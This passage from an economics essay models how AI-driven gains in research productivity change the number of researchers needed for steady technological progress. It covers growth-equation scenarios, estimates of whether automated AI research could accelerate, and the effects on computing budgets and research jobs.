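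Supervisors may not notice such a loss while students have AI. In Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once they no longer had AI, and their scores with it overstated what they could do alone. A supervisor therefore has to see a student work without a model to know whether the student can check a model's work.

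## How many researchers steady progress would need with AI

The growth equation can turn a gain in research productivity into a number of researchers. Let M be the factor by which AI multiplies research productivity, after subtracting the cost of checking. The equation is then

growth of A = M · δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is again the level of technology and S is the number of effective researchers, while λ describes crowding and β describes how quickly progress gets harder. Without AI, M is 1. The examples below assume that technology grows by 1.5% a year and research productivity falls by 5.1% a year. The second figure is a slightly more exact version of the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the US economy. If λ is 1, β is then 3.4.

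### A gain that comes once

Suppose AI doubles research productivity once, and a country wants progress to continue at its old pace. If λ is 1, it needs only half as many researchers at first. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so the number it needs still rises by 5.1% a year. With g as the growth rate of technology, the number is back at its old level after

years gained = ln M / (βg) = 0.693 / 0.051 = 13.6

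Crowding does not change this result. At λ = 0.75, the number of researchers can fall further at first, to 40% of its old level, but then has to grow by 6.8% a year.

| Rise in research productivity | Years gained, whole economy | Years gained, chip density |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 13.6 | 10 |
| 4 times | 27 | 21 |
| 16 times | 54 | 41 |

The gain M can be at most fourfold when AI's tasks make up half of the cost and σ is 0.5. The largest gain in Anthropic's scenarios is sixteenfold. The number of years gained is proportional to the logarithm of M, so a sixteenfold gain adds only four times as many years as a doubling.

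The country could also keep all its researchers and have faster progress instead. If S stays constant, the equation gives

growth after t years = M · g / (1 + M · βg · t)

where g is the growth rate just before the gain.

| Years after the gain | Growth with doubled productivity | Growth without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 0.5% |

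Growth doubles at once but returns to 1.5% after 9.8 years, rather than 13.6, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. A tenfold gain keeps growth above 1.5% for only 17.6 years, and no one-off gain, however large, can do so for more than 19.6 years. The tenfold gain is still very valuable because technology nearly doubles in those 17.6 years, whereas without AI the same researchers would have improved it by only about a fifth.

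### A gain that grows every year

If AI keeps improving research, M rises every year. For technology to grow at a constant rate, M · S^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant, which requires

growth rate of S = (βg − growth rate of M) / λ

| Yearly growth of M | Required growth in researchers, λ = 1 | Required growth in researchers, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
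| 8% | −2.9% | −5.8% |

In the last row, a country could cut its research workforce every year and still make steady progress. The threshold of 5.1% is not very high compared with recent AI progress. If the seven hours a week that scientists report saving make them 21% more productive, and that gain built up over the four years since ChatGPT's release, M has grown by 4.8% a year. But the time savings are self-reported, and the gains may not continue.

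It is also hard to tell a continuing gain from a one-off gain that spreads slowly. Suppose a tool doubles the productivity of everyone who uses it, and all researchers adopt it over ten years. Average productivity then rises by about 7% a year, more than enough to offset the decline, but the rise ends when the last researcher has adopted the tool.

M can also keep rising because AI takes over more tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, studied this case. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, who built the bottleneck model, and Charles, who wrote the growth equation.) In their model, machines gradually take over tasks that cannot easily replace one another, in research as well as in the production of goods. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks and do more of each. If machines do their own tasks cheaply enough, and λ is 1, then

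growth rate of M = x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.5, an x of about 2.6% would offset the 5.1% decline and keep the required number of researchers constant. At σ = 0, x would have to be 5.1%.

This automation has to be in addition to what was already happening. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American private business each year since 1950. If research was automated at a similar rate, the 5.1% yearly fall in its productivity happened despite that automation.

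Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, explosive growth is possible if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas. If even a few essential tasks always need people, the gains eventually stop.

### Better technology, better research tools

So far, M has grown independently of everything else in the equation. But better technology can itself improve research tools, as better computers do. The simplest way to include this is to set M = A^θ, so that each 1% improvement in technology makes research about θ% more productive. (Benjamin Jones's θ, which describes substitutability, is a different quantity.) The equation becomes

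growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(θ−β)

There are three cases:

- If θ is below β, steady progress still needs more researchers, but their number only has to grow by (β − θ)g/λ a year. With λ at 1, a θ of 1.7 halves the required growth to about 2.6%.
- If θ equals β, better tools exactly offset the growing difficulty, and a constant number of researchers sustains steady growth.
- If θ exceeds β, growth accelerates even with a constant number of researchers.

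The middle case requires far larger gains in research productivity for the whole economy than for chips. With a β of 3.4, each doubling of the economy's technology would have to make research about ten times as productive. For chips, where β is about 0.19, each doubling of density would have to make chip research only 14% more productive.

AI would have to provide this feedback in addition to what already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. The measured β already includes the help from those tools, and research productivity still fell.

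Growth can also accelerate very slowly. In the third case, technology would in theory become infinite after 1/((θ − β)g) years. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti calculated this time as 178 years for an equation of the same form, with an exponent of 0.4 in place of θ − β and initial growth of 1.4%. Physical limits would intervene before then, so the result mainly shows how gradual such an "explosion" could be.

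### When AI does the AI research

Feedback could be much faster in AI research. Suppose AI did all of this research and A measured the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S would be proportional to A. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress would accelerate if λ is greater than β, because each doubling of efficiency would supply more research effort than the next doubling needs.

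Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either number. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the whole economy it is 1.5/5.1, or about 0.3. For chip density it is about 5, but chips by themselves can't do chip research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same test for AI, in which the conventional model implies that fully automated research would accelerate if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

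Tadepalli collects several published estimates of this ratio for software and adds one for the efficiency of running AI models.

| Area | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

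Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that fully automated AI research could therefore produce much better systems within months, even without more computing power.

These estimates imply very different outcomes. Suppose AI already did all AI research, λ were 1 and software efficiency were growing 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates. Efficiency would in theory become infinite in a little over two years with a ratio of 1.89, and in about 17 years with a ratio of 1.07. With a ratio of 0.83, progress would slow down.

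Small changes in what counts as effort can also move the ratio across the threshold. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year. If computing made up half of research effort and tripled every year, the ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.94. Crowding could also lower the ratio. Past growth in staff may be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of copies of one model work at once, and if λ were a tenth lower, the ratio would be 0.96.

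AI does not yet do all AI research, so Tadepalli uses two conditions, both of which have to hold for progress to accelerate indefinitely with fixed computing and staff:

- AI must become efficient fast enough at the tasks it already does: λη > β, where η is the percentage rise in efficiency for each 1% rise in A.
- AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough: λμ > (1 − σ)β, where μ is the percentage fall in the human share for each 1% rise in A.

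Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew each uncertain input from a range of published values. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement would help most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The model also leaves out the need for computing in training and experiments, which could stop an acceleration even if both conditions hold.

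Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI helps AI research. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model ability raised research effort by at least 15%. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

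Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. They take a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast, and spread that speed-up over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. They consider even the fourfold speed-up too high, so the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself at that time, though they think it is getting stronger. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold speed-up, which would put the figure almost exactly at the threshold if models had gained only those 16 points. But the internal models behind that report have probably gained more, which would lower the figure. Research also needs computing, which limits how much research effort increases when researchers work faster.

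The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken if AI improves only some of the processes needed to train a model and the others become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also think AI may get much better at AI research and other easily checked work but improve less elsewhere. Faster AI research would then do little to reduce the number of researchers needed in medicine or materials science.

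Progress in one field can also help others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that improve one another's tools, and adds a second loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation advances fast enough. Full automation is a strong assumption, since agents still need help with many research tasks. But the model gives a reason to study sectors together as well as one at a time, because weak feedback in each may add up.

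### Weak links and a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti find a much more gradual effect for the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit production "weak links". Cognitive tasks now make up a third of the economy. If AI did all of them infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18% at σ = 0.3 or 50% at σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation and research drive each other. Ideas make machines and workers more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, with a β of 3. They run the model under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve relative to people.

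| | AI continues the historical pattern | Every sector becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Φ plays the same role here as the comparison between θ and β. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit even if the population stays constant. Below 1, long-run growth is

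Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, that is 19% a year, but the economy approaches this rate so slowly that incomes are only 13% above their old trend in 2060. In the second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti simulated the historical scenario twice, once with every task eventually automated and once with 3% of tasks always done by humans. The long-run outcomes differ completely, but growth is indistinguishable for about 75 years. Data from the next few decades may therefore be of little help in predicting whether growth will eventually explode or fade.

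The results also depend on uncertain inputs. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list each industry's tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also mark the March 2026 version as preliminary. In the January slides, σ was 0.5 instead of 0.3 and Φ was 1.40, so growth eventually exploded even in the historical scenario, but incomes in 2060 were still only 19% above trend. The predicted slow start is therefore more robust than the long-run prediction.

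A slow acceleration may be enough for steady progress. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In slides for a talk on the essay, Jones also describes a "business as usual" scenario. Electricity, computers and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and AI may be the latest technology to do so. In the equation, M would then grow only fast enough to offset part of the decline, and more researchers would offset the rest.

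### Could the bottlenecks disappear sooner?

The blog Bayesian Investor objects to the historical data because past rates of automation may be a poor guide to future ones. Past machines each did one kind of task, but today's AI learns in ways that transfer between tasks. The blog's author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blog argues that once human tasks are no longer the bottlenecks, it hardly matters how low σ is for human work.

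That last step is correct within the model, so the dispute is mostly about when robots will be good enough. The blog's main evidence is that AI completes ever longer tasks on computers, and its assumption is that physical tasks will follow. Automated laboratories so far provide limited support for that assumption, since they handle only certain kinds of experiments. By July, according to the blog, Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, higher than in March but less than half of the blog's forecast.

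Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical analysis but questions whether its parameters will stay the same. Companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that slow them down, whereas in the model new ideas improve all tasks together. Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a separate workforce that can grow quickly, and expects AI to change the idea production function. AI may lower β by making earlier work easier to find and combine, and raise λ by helping scientists choose better experiments.

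If β fell by half, from 3.4 to 1.7, the required growth in researchers would also halve, from 5.1% to about 2.6% a year. But if AI increased crowding and λ fell from 1 to 0.75, the requirement would rise to 6.8%. The evidence so far is mixed. AI models have connected distant fields in theoretical physics, but companies have also duplicated each other's proofs. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models with them. Tadepalli and Davidson and colleagues have since built models in which AI research has its own feedback loop, and their results range from slowing progress to an explosion within years.

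### Computing as research effort

S counts effective researchers, so the formulas do not directly give the number of people. Suppose a field has 1,000 effective researchers and spends two thirds of its budget on wages, which pays for 667 people. If AI doubles research productivity, the field needs only 500 effective researchers to make the same progress. If half of the smaller budget then goes to computing, the field employs 250 people. After 13.6 years it needs 1,000 effective researchers again, which at the same split means 500 people and computing worth 500 salaries.

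Computing can therefore supply part of the growth in research effort that steady progress requires. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort as the average growth of people and computing, weighted by their shares of spending. If computing accounts for a third of spending and the number of people stays constant, computing has to grow by 15.3% a year to raise effort by 5.1%. If computing's share falls to a sixth, as can happen when computing gets cheaper and σ is below 1, computing has to grow by about 31% a year.

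Such calculations must not count cheaper computing twice. Suppose a laboratory's budget stays the same but buys twice as much computing. By the wage measure, the number of effective researchers stays the same, so the extra results appear as a higher M. Cunningham and colleagues' measure counts the extra computing as more research effort, so M doesn't rise. Either method works, but using both at once would exaggerate AI's contribution.

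AI companies already rely on very fast growth in both staff and computing. Staff at the leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Much of this computing is research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

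Neither input can grow at that pace for long. Companies would run out of money, electricity or sites, and local opposition is already an obstacle, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. If inputs grow more slowly and the feedback from AI is still too weak to compensate, AI progress will slow, and M will probably rise more slowly in every field that uses AI.

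### Fewer researchers per discovery, but not necessarily fewer jobs

The calculations hold the pace of progress constant, but companies and governments may want more progress when it costs less. If research productivity rises by a factor of M, each discovery costs 1/M as much. Let ε be the percentage by which the number of discoveries that funders want rises when the cost falls by 1%. Total research effort then changes by a factor of

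M^(ε−1)

If productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, research effort rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, it falls by 29%. If ε is 1, it stays the same, as it does for a government with a fixed research budget. Such a government gets more discoveries, though it may employ fewer people. For example, if computing rises from a third of the budget to half, the number of researchers falls by a quarter.

Nobody knows ε for research as a whole, and it probably differs between fields. A drug company may want many more candidates if each has a better chance of success, but not if it already has too few patients for its trials. In pure mathematics, if proofs take much less work, universities may pay for more explanation instead of more theorems.

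The demand for people also depends on how much of their job AI can do. Charles Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but today there are more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when a machine does one part of a job cheaply, the other parts can become more valuable. Jones thinks wages can rise even if AI does 75% of a job's tasks. For researchers, the remaining tasks might be choosing problems, running experiments and deciding which results to trust.

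By the same reasoning, wages should fall where AI does the whole job. Jones expects this for Uber drivers. A research assistant who only cleans data or formats references is in a similar position, because even if demand for that work rose a lot, most of the extra spending would go to computing. A field could therefore employ more senior researchers and fewer assistants.
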